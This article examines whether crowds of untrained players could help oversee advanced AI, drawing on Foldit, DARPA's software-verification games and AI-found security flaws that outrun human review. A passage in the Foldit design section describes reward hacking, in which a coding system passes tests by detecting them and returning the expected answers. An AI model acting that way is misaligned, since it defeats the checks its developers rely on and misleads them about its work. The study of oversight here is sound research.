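# Can crowds of untrained players help oversee advanced AI?

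## What would it mean for a crowd of players to oversee an AI?

Crowd oversight of AI is the idea that large numbers of people without professional training in a subject, some of them perhaps playing a game, could help check what AI systems produce. It combines two lines of work that developed mostly separately. Since the early 2000s, designers have built online games in which players do useful work, such as labelling photographs, folding proteins in the puzzle game Foldit, tracing neurons and helping to prove software correct. Meanwhile, AI safety researchers have been asking how people can keep supervising systems that work faster than they do and, in a growing number of subjects, better. Whether these researchers can learn from the games depends on what the players were actually doing and how anyone could tell that they had done it well.

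### The terms

*Oversight* means checking what an AI system produces or does, in order to correct or reject its work or to train the system. For example, an editor oversees an AI system when they compare its summary of an article with the original and send the summary back because a date is wrong.

*Scalable oversight*, which some researchers call amplified oversight, means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind research agenda, gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that such a contract does what the client wanted. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few suspect lines, and a person could then quickly judge whether they are flawed. The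 DeepMind researchers aim for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons for its output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the goal more simply, as a weaker system reliably supervising a stronger one.

Overseeing an AI can be difficult because people lack either the time or the ability to check its work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of the oversight problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. A crowd is an obvious way to supply more hours, but a much less obvious way to make up for a lack of ability.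 A thousand people who cannot follow a proof cannot together replace one person who can, unless someone divides the proof into steps they can follow.

Splitting a task into smaller ones that people can do or judge separately is called *decomposition*. With the contract, one person might check only whether clause 14 lets the supplier raise its prices, while another checks whether clause 62 removes that right. Somebody still has to choose the pieces and combine the answers.

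A *non-expert* is a person without professional training in the subject at hand, though they may be practised at the game or rating task. A retired bus driver who has spent five years folding proteins on a screen is still a non-expert in biochemistry. "Crowd" is a looser term. In *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a survey for machine-learning researchers, Vaughan (2018) uses "crowdsourcing" for paid and volunteer work by both experts and non-experts. Most of the research she covers used paid workers, mostly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Much of what we know about crowds therefore comes from people working for money, and players may behave differently.

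A *game with a purpose* is a game whose play yields useful work, such as a label, a proof step or a protein model. In the ESP Game (2003), two strangers saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word, which then became a label for the picture. Players only had to match, not be right, but the picture was all they had in common, so describing it was the easiest way to match. By July 2008, about 200,000 players had supplied more than 50 million labels.

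### Producing, judging and finding flaws

A crowd could do three jobs for an overseer. It could produce its own solution, which the overseer could use in place of the AI's or compare with it. It could judge the AI's outputs, by marking each one right or wrong or by choosing the better of two. Or it could search an output for flaws. Vaughan's survey similarly distinguishes crowds that generate data from crowds that evaluate and debug models.

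When a crowd produces solutions, its success depends on its best player. If each player independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of 5,000 players succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 per cent. The thousands of failures do almost no harm, provided that something can identify the correct solution. When the crowd judges solutions instead, and all 5,000 people vote on whether a proposed one is correct, the few who understand it have little influence on the result. A judging crowd is therefore only as good as its typical member, unless the organiser can identify the good judges and give them more weight.

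On the other hand, judging is usually the easier job for any one person. Shah and colleagues note that when training chatbots, people can rate AI outputs more easily, quickly and cheaply than they can write example answers. They compare this to the distinction in computer science between problems that are easy to solve and problems whose solutions are easy to verify. They also note that some solutions are hard even to verify, and that some AI outputs may be too difficult for a person to evaluate without help.

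Searching for flaws, like production, can succeed through one person, such as a player who notices that a citation is invented. But someone has to judge whether each reported flaw is real, and a crowd that reports many false ones can use up more expert time than it saves. A crowd that finds no flaws may also have missed some.

### How anyone knows that the crowd was right

Some tasks come with a *mechanical check*, an automatic test of a contribution. A program can compute an energy score for a folded protein, and a proof checker can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. A project with such a check can accept contributions from anyone, because bad ones fail the test and nobody needs to know or trust the contributor. But the check catches only the errors it tests for, so a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

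For other tasks, the answer becomes known later. Vaughan includes forecasting political and economic events among the jobs that people and machines have done together. An election forecast, for example, can be checked on election night. That is too late to help with decisions made months earlier, but it lets an organiser learn which forecasters to listen to next time.

Other tasks have neither a mechanical check nor an answer that arrives later, such as judging whether a summary is fair or whether an AI's account of its own reasons is true. In some of these cases, the crowd's opinion is itself the standard. Vaughan describes researchers who asked crowds whether the topics a program had found in a set of documents were coherent. If people find a topic incoherent, hardly any further fact could prove them wrong. Oversight more often involves a harder case, in which there is a correct answer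 but nobody can establish it before the output is used, or perhaps ever.

Results from science games like Foldit are hard to carry over to AI oversight, because in those games a machine checks what people produce, while in oversight people check what a machine produces. Where a good mechanical check exists, the developer hardly needs people. Shah and colleagues consider amplified oversight unnecessary in such cases, because the developer can use the result of the check directly as a training reward. The tasks for which an AI developer would most want strangers' help therefore lack the mechanical check that made it safe to let strangers fold proteins. The games can still show that untrained people acquire real skill and that some of them will work hard for no pay, but it would take separate evidence to show that those people can tell good from bad without a mechanical check.

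Such evidence is awkward to collect. To test whether a method makes judges more accurate, an experimenter needs a *reference answer*, the answer scored as correct, and so must use questions that somebody can already answer and then put the judges at a disadvantage. Shah and colleagues describe two usual ways to do this, hiding information from the judge or using a weaker AI model as the judge, and find drawbacks in both. A judge who lacks only a document can reason as well as before, but a future AI may also reason and persuade better than the person judging it.

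### A backlog of unchecked findings

In software security, AI already produces findings faster than people can check them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to its strongest models to find vulnerabilities, the software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, reports what it finds to each project's maintainers, and keeps a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a count of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed at the start of November. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193 more. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming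 Findings* (2026) reports that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total of candidate flaws grew by 11,813 and the number of recorded fixes grew by 15.

The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 patched flaws, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to method. Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck, which he notes sells vulnerability data, counts only entries with the status "fixed". A flaw may also have been checked but not yet fixed, since writing a patch takes time too.

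The shortage of checkers shows more clearly at an earlier step, the review of candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates by 2 November, or about 17 per cent. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate what its models find.

If reports aren't reviewed before they are sent, maintainers have to check them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, with a warning that they might contain false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity, according to Poireault. The outside firms, by contrast, had confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. Curl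 is only one project, and some of the gap is due to definitions, because Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

This job includes all three kinds of task. When a report includes an input that is supposed to crash a program, anyone can run it as a mechanical check. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable sign than its own confirmation rate, though a lagging one. Severity remains a matter of judgement, and ratings differ widely. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. An untrained player could run the crashing input, but so could a script, and the player would have little basis for rating severity. The backlog is good evidence that checkers are scarce, but it does little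 to show that amateurs could do the checking.

AI companies face a similar problem with their own code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that this volume risks overwhelming human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to such volumes. They propose using independent auditors rather than a crowd. The auditors would question the responsible staff, who would have to explain the work without AI assistance.

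### The arguments for and against a crowd

One argument for using crowds is their size. The ESP Game drew 200,000 players with no reward beyond points, and a developer that could interest even a small fraction of that many people in checking AI outputs would gain more hours of work than it could hire. Outsiders are also independent. They have no product to release, so they can reach verdicts that employees might have reasons to avoid, as long as the developer doesn't choose which outputs they see. People and models also make different mistakes, so each can catch some of what the other misses. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found in a study of fact-checking that combining human and AI ratings worked better than using either alone. Some division of the work may also be unavoidable. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers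 a future in which no single human expert can verify all of an AI's output, although a panel of specialists would solve that problem at least as well as a crowd of players.

The work may, however, be too difficult for the players. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems had begun to produce outputs that non-experts, people short of time and sometimes even experts find difficult to understand, and the systems have improved a great deal since. Adding players does not correct a misunderstanding that everyone shares. If an argument is wrong in a way that most people find convincing, ten thousand players will endorse it more confidently than ten. AI raters are also cheaper, do not get bored and can keep pace with the models they check, so a crowd would have to catch enough of what they miss to justify the cost of running it. For sufficiently powerful systems, Shah and colleagues would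 use AI for much of the checking rather than rely purely on human overseers. They would generally keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring so that human values still govern the result, but they call the form of that involvement "an open question".

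## What did Foldit players achieve, and what did AlphaFold change?

Much of the evidence that untrained people can do difficult scientific work in a game comes from Foldit, which researchers at the University of Washington released in May 2008. In the early years, its players predicted the shapes of natural proteins, which the AI system AlphaFold now does far better than they ever did. Players also designed new proteins, and along the way they found so many flaws in the game's scoring that the developers had to rewrite parts of it.

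### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard types. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of amino acids from a gene, but the shape is hard to observe. Proteins are too small for a light microscope, and the method that usually gives the most detail requires a crystal, which many proteins never form. Protein structure prediction is the attempt to work out the shape from the order of amino acids alone.

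A chain naturally tends to settle into the shape with the lowest energy, so prediction is a search for that shape. Koepnick (2019), in *Protein design by citizen scientists*, his doctoral thesis on Foldit, explains that the search needs a formula for the energy of any given shape and a way of choosing which shapes to try. The formula in Foldit comes from Rosetta, a modelling program developed in the laboratory of the biochemist David Baker. It adds up separate terms for the forces between atoms:

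E(total) = E(van der Waals) + E(electrostatic) + E(hydrogen bonds) + …

The van der Waals term, for example, rises steeply when atoms come too close together. Choosing which shapes to try was harder, because even a small protein has about a thousand separate ways to bend or twist. When Rosetta failed, it was usually because it had never tried the right shape, not because it had misjudged that shape's energy. People could therefore help by proposing shapes, even if they knew no chemistry, because the program did the scoring.

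Before Foldit, Baker's group ran Rosetta on volunteers' home computers, with a screen saver that showed the protein as it folded. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker* (2020), Baker recalls letters from volunteers who thought that the computer was folding the protein badly and that they could do better.

### How a puzzle works

*The challenge of designing scientific discovery games* (Cooper, Treuille and colleagues, 2010) describes a typical prediction puzzle. Scientists post a protein on the game's server, usually for a week. The protein starts partly folded, or sometimes as a straight chain. The screen colours each stretch of the chain from red to green according to how well it scores, and marks specific faults. Spiky red balls show where atoms overlap, red bubbles mark empty spaces inside the protein, and yellow spheres mark water-repelling parts that are exposed but should be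 buried inside.

A player who sees a yellow sphere on the outside of the protein can drag the chain to open a gap in the middle, stretch a virtual rubber band between two points to pull the loose part in, and freeze the parts that already look right. If this leaves atoms overlapping, the player can run the built-in optimisers, which are simplified versions of Rosetta's routines. "Shake" tries different positions for the side groups that branch off the chain, "wiggle" nudges the chain towards lower energy, and "rebuild" replaces one stretch of the chain with a different fragment.

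The score changes as the player works. It is the Rosetta energy with the sign reversed, so lower energy earns more points, and each player's best score sets their rank. The developers cannot award points for reaching the right answer to a live puzzle because nobody knows it, so players compete against one another. They can also form groups and improve each other's models.

### Players against the computer

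*Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper, Khatib and colleagues, 2010) compared Foldit players with one of Rosetta's automatic routines on ten "blind" puzzles, meaning that no public database held the answer, or the structure of a closely related protein, while the puzzle was open. The researchers measured the average distance in ångströms between each side's best-scoring model and the true structure. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom.

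The players did better on five puzzles and about equally well on three. On the other two, Rosetta came closer, but both sides' models were basically wrong. Two of the five wins were large. In one, the starting shape had two neighbouring strands in each other's places. To swap them, a player had to pull much of the protein apart, losing points for a while, before putting it back together. Only 8 per cent of the players managed this, though one would have been enough. Rosetta produced some half-swapped shapes but discarded them because their energy was too high. The players' best-scoring model ended up 1.4 ångströms from the true structure, and Rosetta's ended up 4.5 ångströms away.

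The other three wins were by less than one ångström each, and ten puzzles is a small sample. The figure of "over 57,000 players" often cited with this result is the total for Foldit's first two years and roughly 600 puzzles. The players also had trouble when they started from a straight chain. Peter Wolynes, a protein scientist outside the project, said in Scientific American's *Gaming the System* (2010) that computers were still better at that stage, and that people became useful once there was a partly folded shape to pull apart.

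A year later, Foldit players helped solve a protein structure, a result that made international headlines. The protein was a protease from Mason-Pfizer monkey virus, which causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Crystallographers had tried for over a decade to determine its structure. They had crystals and X-ray data, but they needed a roughly correct model to turn the data into a structure, and none of the models they tried had worked. Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues (2011), in *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease*, gave Foldit players ten rough models from another laboratory method and three weeks to improve them. The player spvincent fixed the strands, teammate grabhorn improved the core, and a third player, mimi, tucked in a loose loop. The researchers then tested the top-scoring models against the X-ray data. Mimi's fitted well enough to use, and they completed the structure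 a few days later.

The X-ray data gave the researchers a second check, independent of the Rosetta score, so they did not have to trust the game. They chose this protein from those an earlier automatic method had failed to solve, judging it the most suitable for Foldit because it was fairly small and folded as a single unit.

### Where players failed

The players' record looks weaker in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams from around the world predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published. In 2008, Baker's team submitted Foldit models for nine proteins. Specialists, not the players, chose these entries from pools that often held thousands of models. One Foldit entry came first for its protein and three others came second. But the team also submitted models made without Foldit, and in the rankings given by Cooper, Treuille and colleagues, the best of these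 beat the best Foldit entry on five of the nine proteins. Foldit had supplied most of the team's entries for eight of the nine.

In 2010, Foldit entered the contest as its own team. Where scientists already knew the structure of a related protein, the players did worse than the best methods, because they minimised the energy so hard that they pulled the outer parts of the chain away from the correct positions found in the related protein. Where no related structure was known, they started from models that Rosetta had already optimised with the same energy formula. Almost any change lowered the score, so most players made tiny adjustments to shapes that were wrong overall. For the last protein in the contest's refinement category, the developers spoiled the doubtful parts of the starting model so that players would have room to improve it. A Foldit team then produced the best entry for this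 protein, which was the hardest refinement problem that year.

Two episodes come closer to oversight, because the players had to judge a machine's work. In one of the ten blind puzzles, they received ten Rosetta models and did best by starting from the one closest to the true structure. For one protein in the 2010 contest, Rosetta had produced an excellent model but ranked it fourth of its five. A Foldit team chose that model and improved it into the best entry from any group. Both cases are encouraging, because untrained people corrected a program's ranking of its own outputs. But the players could work on each candidate and watch the score, so they were not judging by eye alone. The researchers also chose to describe these two cases because they went well. On the other proteins in that category, there was no good model to find, and the players refined bad ones without bringing them closer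 to the true structure.

### Writing the skill down

From 2009, players could save a series of moves as a "recipe", a small program that others could run, copy and change. In *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011) counted 5,488 different recipes in use over three and a half months. Players ran the most popular one, Blue Fuse, 24,273 times. A player with the username Vertex had built it partly from another player's recipe, and other players later made many variants of it.

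Blue Fuse repeatedly weakens the repulsion between atoms, lets the protein squeeze together, and then restores the repulsion so the protein relaxes into a better-packed shape. Over the same period, scientists in Baker's group had independently developed a very similar method, Fast Relax, but had not yet published it. The researchers compared both methods, and an older one from 2002, on 6,758 models of 62 proteins. Blue Fuse beat the 2002 method but lost to Fast Relax. When the researchers rebuilt Fast Relax from the simpler tools available in the game, Blue Fuse was better on runs shorter than 200 seconds, and players typically ran Blue Fuse for about 122 seconds. So the players, most of whom had no training in the field, had roughly matched the experts' new idea and tuned it to their own working conditions.

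The researchers found no recipe, however, that produced top models without human intervention. Much of the skill lay in knowing when to run each one. Khatib explained in the University of Washington's *Paper uncovers power of Foldit gamers' strategies* (2011) that even Blue Fuse gives no advantage if used at the wrong time.

### Designing proteins and exploiting the score

Protein design reverses the prediction problem. The player chooses both a new shape and a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. Foldit players started with a straight chain of 60 to 100 identical amino acids and had seven days to turn it into a design. A laboratory could then make the protein and see whether it folded, but the ranking still depended on the Rosetta energy.

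The players soon found designs that scored very well but would almost certainly not fold as intended. Some built one long coil, or helix, entirely from amino acids that mix well with water. It had excellent energy but no water-repelling core, which is much of what holds a real protein together. The developers then required at least 30 per cent of the amino acids to be buried. Players responded by packing the core with the two smallest amino acids, which let the chain sit very close to itself and scored well, but could leave the protein shifting between several shapes. So the developers banned those two from helices and from sheets, which are flat structures made of strands lying side by side. Players also used large amino acids that earned points for weak contacts even when badly packed, and the developers added a penalty for that.

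With these rules in place, players made designs that looked like an expert's, but almost all were bundles of helices, which Rosetta tends to score most favourably. With a limit on helices, players made more varied designs, but most failed in the laboratory. Koepnick and Haydon (2019), in a blog post also titled *Protein design by citizen scientists*, describe this as a serious roadblock. The team announced its first mixed designs for testing in February 2015 and had no further news for two years. Players then noticed a discrepancy in the design tools, which led the scientists to discover that Rosetta underestimated the energy of certain strained bends in the chain. Professional users had never run into this error because they built their designs from pieces of natural proteins, in which such bends are rare.

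| Round | What the developers had changed | Designs tested | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bundles of helices | Three rules against the early exploits | 12 | 6 |
| 2. Mixed helices and sheets | A limit on helices | 37 | 4 |
| 3. Mixed helices and sheets | Corrected energy formula, a rule on loops, new tools | 97 | 46 |

*De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (*Nature*, 2019) reported that 56 of 146 designs folded in total, meaning that the protein stayed in solution as single molecules and had about the expected mix of helices and sheets. The team worked out detailed structures for four designs, and all four closely matched the players' models. The third round's success rate of 47 per cent was higher than in earlier reports of similar designs by professionals. That rate covers only the designs the team chose to test, not a typical player's work. Players produced more than ten million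 models, according to the review *Recent advances in de novo protein design* (2021). The team selected mostly from the top scorers and tested only designs for which a separate computer prediction, starting from the sequence, arrived at the intended shape.

AI developers face the same problem when they train a system by reinforcement learning. They score its behaviour with a number called a reward, which is supposed to rise when the system does the task well, and adjust the system towards whatever raised the reward. If the reward for a coding system is the share of tests its program passes, correct code will raise it, but so will code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. The long helix was the same kind of solution. In both cases, the score was a good guide to quality among the solutions its makers had in mind, but a strong search found solutions they hadn't considered.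 This can happen without bad intentions. Foldit's players were not cheating, since the developers had asked them for the highest score.

A bigger crowd makes the problem worse. If a design's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve centered on zero, a design that scores six will on average have a quality of three and an error of three. Searching through more designs raises the best score, but on average half of each gain is error. If large errors are more common than large differences in quality, more than half of the gain is error.

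But the players were very useful for finding flaws in the score. Koepnick argues that experts explore these flaws less because they are trying to solve a scientific problem, not get a high score. The correction to the strained bends became standard in Rosetta, including for professional users. An AI developer might similarly ask a crowd to find outputs that earn a high reward but are obviously bad. The developer would still need a way to confirm that they were bad, as the Foldit team did with expertise and laboratory tests.

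### How few players did the work

Koepnick counts 3,302 participants in the design puzzles. Of these, 36 players, about one in 90, produced the 56 successful designs, and the most successful player had ten. He fairly points out that 36 is many more than one or two exceptional people, and that 19 of the designs were collaborations. The count also leaves out players whose designs would have folded but never scored high enough for the laboratory to test. Still, a developer should probably expect to find dozens of capable overseers rather than thousands.

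Few of the top-ranked players in the 2010 study worked in biochemistry. In Koepnick's survey of the design players, 61 per cent had no education beyond a bachelor's degree, and 43 per cent had learned most of what they knew about proteins from Foldit. Only 324 people answered, though, and keen players were probably more likely to reply. Rankings in prediction and design puzzles were strongly correlated (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that skill carries over between the two tasks, although people who play a lot would also rank highly in both.

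It is less clear how long players take to become good. Newcomers start with short tutorial levels, which the developers revised after tracking where people gave up. Beginner puzzles stay open for a month and show the true structure as a transparent guide. Neither the tutorials nor the beginner puzzles show how many months pass between a player's first puzzle and first useful result. That number would matter a great deal for AI oversight, since models may change faster than players can learn to check them.

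### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is a neural network trained on protein structures that scientists had already worked out. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and related sequences from other organisms, without anyone adjusting the chain by hand. In the 2020 round of CASP, its second version came close to laboratory accuracy on most of the proteins. John Jumper, one of its lead scientists, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (Science Friday interview). Baker received a share of the same prize for protein design.

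For ordinary proteins, AlphaFold ended the need for a crowd of human predictors. A crystallographer with a problem like the monkey virus protein would now probably try an AlphaFold model first. Baker had already said in his April 2020 interview, before that CASP round, that the game had started with prediction and was now for design. In one of Foldit's *Office Hours*, online chats between players and developers, a player asked for a sandbox in which to design proteins with AlphaFold. The player spvincent, who had made the first breakthrough on the virus protein years earlier, replied, "I was thinking the same thing!"

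Players now also correct errors in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental protein structures that such systems learn from. The archive contains many errors because the people who interpret X-ray data make mistakes. An earlier contest suggested that players could help, because a Foldit team built a more accurate model from X-ray data than trained crystallographers, students or automatic programs did (*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, 2016). In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025), Petrides, Joosten and colleagues gave players 58 poor-quality entries from the archive, one at a time, and received about 80,000 solutions to each. They then ran both the original entry and the best player model through an automatic correction program and compared the results.

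The players' model had better overall quality in 43 of the 58 cases. But this measure covers problems such as overlapping atoms and unlikely angles, which the Foldit score already rewards players for fixing. A more independent test is how well a model fits X-ray data that the correction program has set aside. By that test, only eight models changed significantly, four for the better and four for the worse. So the players made the structures more physically plausible, but it is less certain that they made them more accurate. The correction program now compares both versions and keeps the original if the players' version fits the data clearly worse. It selected the players' version in 42 cases.

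Some of Petrides and colleagues' evidence counts against their closing claim that humanity is "the greatest untapped potential for science". One player, Galaxie, had the winning solution in ten of the 58 puzzles, and some winning solutions came entirely from scripts and automatic tools. The researchers take this as a sign that automatic methods could improve considerably.

Players also design small molecules that might become drugs. *Drugit* (2025) reports that players proposed several thousand molecules over ten rounds, aiming to bind a human protein. A panel of experts did a lot of filtering to help choose which to make. Laboratory tests confirmed that one of these bound to the protein, and in the way its designer had intended. The researchers call this single success a proof of concept.

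In January 2026, Foldit began a puzzle series on two proteins that drug developers have found very hard to target. The series had reached its sixth round by April, according to Foldit's news page. The scoring problems have continued. *Critical regulators with therapeutic potential*, the staff post that introduced the series, describes a starting molecule that binds strongly to both proteins in laboratory tests. A player commented that the molecule scored badly in the game. Another asked whether one of the limits was too strict for such a large binding site. Sciren, who wrote the post, agreed that this was a good point and said the team would adjust the objectives in later puzzles.

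### What the crowd depended on

Because Foldit scored solutions automatically, experts didn't have to review every one. With 80,000 solutions to a puzzle, an expert who spent one minute on each would need more than seven months of eight-hour working days. The score also helped players learn, because they could see within seconds whether a move had helped. Someone who judges whether an AI's legal advice is sound gets no such feedback, and might practise for years without improving.

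The problem also suited human vision, because a player can see a hole in a protein, or a loop that sticks out, without knowing the chemistry that makes it a fault. The developers worked to make such faults easy to see, hiding most of the atoms and showing physical forces as coloured shapes. It isn't obvious how to do the same for a long argument or a piece of software, where a fault may have no visible form.

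Finally, the players never worked without experts. Scientists chose the puzzles, ran the laboratory tests that showed when high scores no longer meant good proteins, and changed the rules in response. Foldit's website credits seven university groups with developing the game. Scientists could keep fixing it for over a decade because whether a protein folds doesn't depend on its score. Games in which players help prove software correct also have a strict mechanical check, but their designers have to turn logic into something players can see.

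## Did verification games help prove software correct?

Between 2012 and 2015, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded five teams to build online games in which untrained players would help prove that software was free of certain errors. Proof checkers checked the players' work automatically, and even more strictly than Foldit did. Players contributed to real proofs, but few kept playing, and many of their contributions were useless. In one direct comparison, an automatic solver achieved slightly more in about an hour than paid workers did in 191 hours.

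### Why proofs about software need people

Testing shows how a program behaves on the inputs somebody has tried. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property whatever the input, for example that it never reads past the end of a list. Such proofs take a lot of expert labor. *Lessons Learned in Game Development for Crowdsourced Software Formal Verification*, a joint account by the games' developers (Dean, Guarino and colleagues), gives the example of seL4, the core of a small operating system. Developing the tools took nine person-years, and verifying the roughly 9,000 lines of code took another 11. At that rate, verifying the 8.9 million lines of the 2008 Linux kernel would have occupied all of the world's estimated 4,000 specialists for nearly three years. Linux grew by another 4.5 million lines over roughly that time.

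Much of the work consists of writing *annotations*, statements added to the code about what must be true at a certain point. Loops are a common source of difficulty. Consider this one, where n is a whole number:

```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + 2*i - 1
```

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that s ends up equal to n². A tool cannot try every n, but the engineer can add the annotation s = i², which the tool can then prove in two steps. Before the loop starts, s and i² are both zero, so the annotation is true. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is still true afterward, because the pass raises i by one and changes s from i² to i² + 2(i + 1) − 1, which equals (i + 1)². The loop stops when i reaches n, so s then equals n². Engineers call a statement like s = i² a *loop invariant*, and someone has to think of it before the tool can do the routine work of checking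 it.

Automatic tools find many simple invariants by themselves. SRI International's *Crowd-Sourced Help with Emergent Knowledge for Optimized Formal Verification (CHEKOFV)* (2016) explains that when they fail, their estimates of the values a variable could hold become too loose, and they report errors that could never happen. An engineer then has to supply hints, and a hint that works at one point may be too weak or too strong a few lines later. Aaron Tomb, who worked on one of the games at the verification company Galois, said in a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, *Aaron Tomb on crowd-sourced formal verification*, that writing these annotations can take longer than writing the program.

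Dean and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can answer most common questions about software for every possible program. They therefore considered it natural to add human intuition. But the theorem doesn't show that people can do what algorithms can't, so the programme had to test whether players were better than the available tools.

### Turning code into puzzles

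According to DARPA's *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification*, the programme aimed to find out whether large numbers of non-experts could do this work. Its website, Verigames, opened in December 2013 with five games, and five successors followed in May 2015. Each team turned a different part of the verification problem into a puzzle.

| First game | Second game | What players helped to work out |
|---|---|---|
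| Flow Jam | Paradox | Which variables hold which kind of data |
| StormBound | Monster Proof | Facts about the data, or steps towards a proof |
| Xylem | Binary Fission | Loop invariants |
| Ghost Map | Ghost Map: Hyperspace | Which suspicious routes through a program can never occur |
| CircuitBot | Dynamakr | Which places in memory may hold the address of which others |

Paradox, from the University of Washington, is a good example of how solving a puzzle can amount to a proof. Take a program of three lines:

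```
name = read_from_user()
command = name
run(command)
```

This program is dangerous, because a user could type an instruction to delete files instead of a name, and the computer would carry it out. To rule out such attacks, the verification software has to label each variable as trusted or untrusted. Paradox shows the variables as dots, coloured light or dark blue for the two labels, and connects them to constraints that come from the code:

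1. `command` must be trusted, because the program runs it.
2. If `command` is trusted, `name` must be trusted, because `command` is a copy of it.
3. `name` must be untrusted, because it comes from a user.

The player looks for a colouring that satisfies every constraint, but here any choice leaves at least one conflict, which the game marks in red. This conflict corresponds to the security hole. If a programmer changes the second line to `command = quote(name)`, where `quote` makes any text harmless, the second constraint disappears. The player can then avoid any conflict by making `command` trusted and `name` untrusted. The software turns these colours into annotations, which programmers call *types*, and an automatic checker confirms that untrusted text never reaches a command. The player has therefore helped to produce a proof by type checking.

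A solver can handle 50 variables without a player, so Paradox gave players only levels that were too large for a solver to handle alone. Players used "paintbrushes" to select a group of variables, then either set them all to one colour or ran an automatic optimiser on them. Their main job was to decide where to use the optimiser, and in what order. A player who couldn't remove every conflict could still leave less work for an expert.

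### StormBound's true but useless answers

Dean and colleagues give the most complete figures for StormBound, which Galois built with the game studio voidALPHA. The developers ran the software being checked many times and recorded what was in memory at chosen points. Players then looked for patterns in those records. In the loop above, for instance, the recorded values of i and s would include 0 and 0, 1 and 1, 2 and 4, and 3 and 9, and a player might notice that s is always the square of i. StormBound displayed the data as magical energy rather than as numbers, and players described a pattern by casting a spell. The game turned each spell into an *assertion*, a logical statement about the program, which a verification tool could try to use in a proof.

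In all, 10,650 people tried the game, 7,264 of them in the first three weeks. Only 2,048 (about 19 per cent) finished the sixth tutorial, after which players began to contribute. The developers found this encouraging because they estimated that only around 3 per cent of people who play free games usually become paying customers. But the two rates are hard to compare because finishing a tutorial costs nothing.

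Players produced 142,711 valid assertions in 2,919 hours, or about 49 an hour. Existing tools could do about 19 per cent of the verification work without human input. Tools that the developers improved during the programme did another 15 per cent, and the players' assertions added 15 per cent more, for a total of about 49 per cent. The players therefore contributed about as much as the tool improvements, but the developers could reuse those improvements on the next program without recruiting anyone. The percentages count individual properties, so they do not mean that the team had proved half of the software safe.

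Many of the assertions were true but useless. A player might notice that one number was always larger than another when no proof depended on it. Players worked on about 103 lines of code per hour but helped to verify only about 15. Some gave useless answers because the game gave them very high scores for doing so. Like the Foldit players who built long helices, they weren't cheating. Tomb told Muehlhauser that the assertions had been relatively simple and that automated techniques could probably have found them. Players had also missed other assertions that a complete proof would need.

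### How much expert time the games saved

The result most favourable to the games comes from the University of Washington's *Verification Games* (2016). Two developers each annotated the same program until an automatic checker could verify it. One started from the original code and took 45 minutes, with 38 spent on manual work and seven waiting for the checker. The other started from annotations produced through the game and took four minutes, with one spent on manual work. All 23 annotations from the game were correct, so the second developer only had to confirm them.

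Dean and colleagues describe this as a test on Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large amounts of data. In the university's later, more detailed account, the program is instead Nexus-SS, which has 46,224 lines of code. The property being checked was that the program's code contained no passwords or similar secrets.

The comparison left out the time that players spent on the puzzles, the computing time needed to create the levels, and the work of annotating the software libraries that the program used. Those library annotations determine what the proof is about, and both developers would have needed them. Each condition also had only one developer, so some of the difference could be due to differences between the developers. The test shows that an expert can save time when somebody else has already found the right annotations, but not that using game players is the most efficient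 way to find them.

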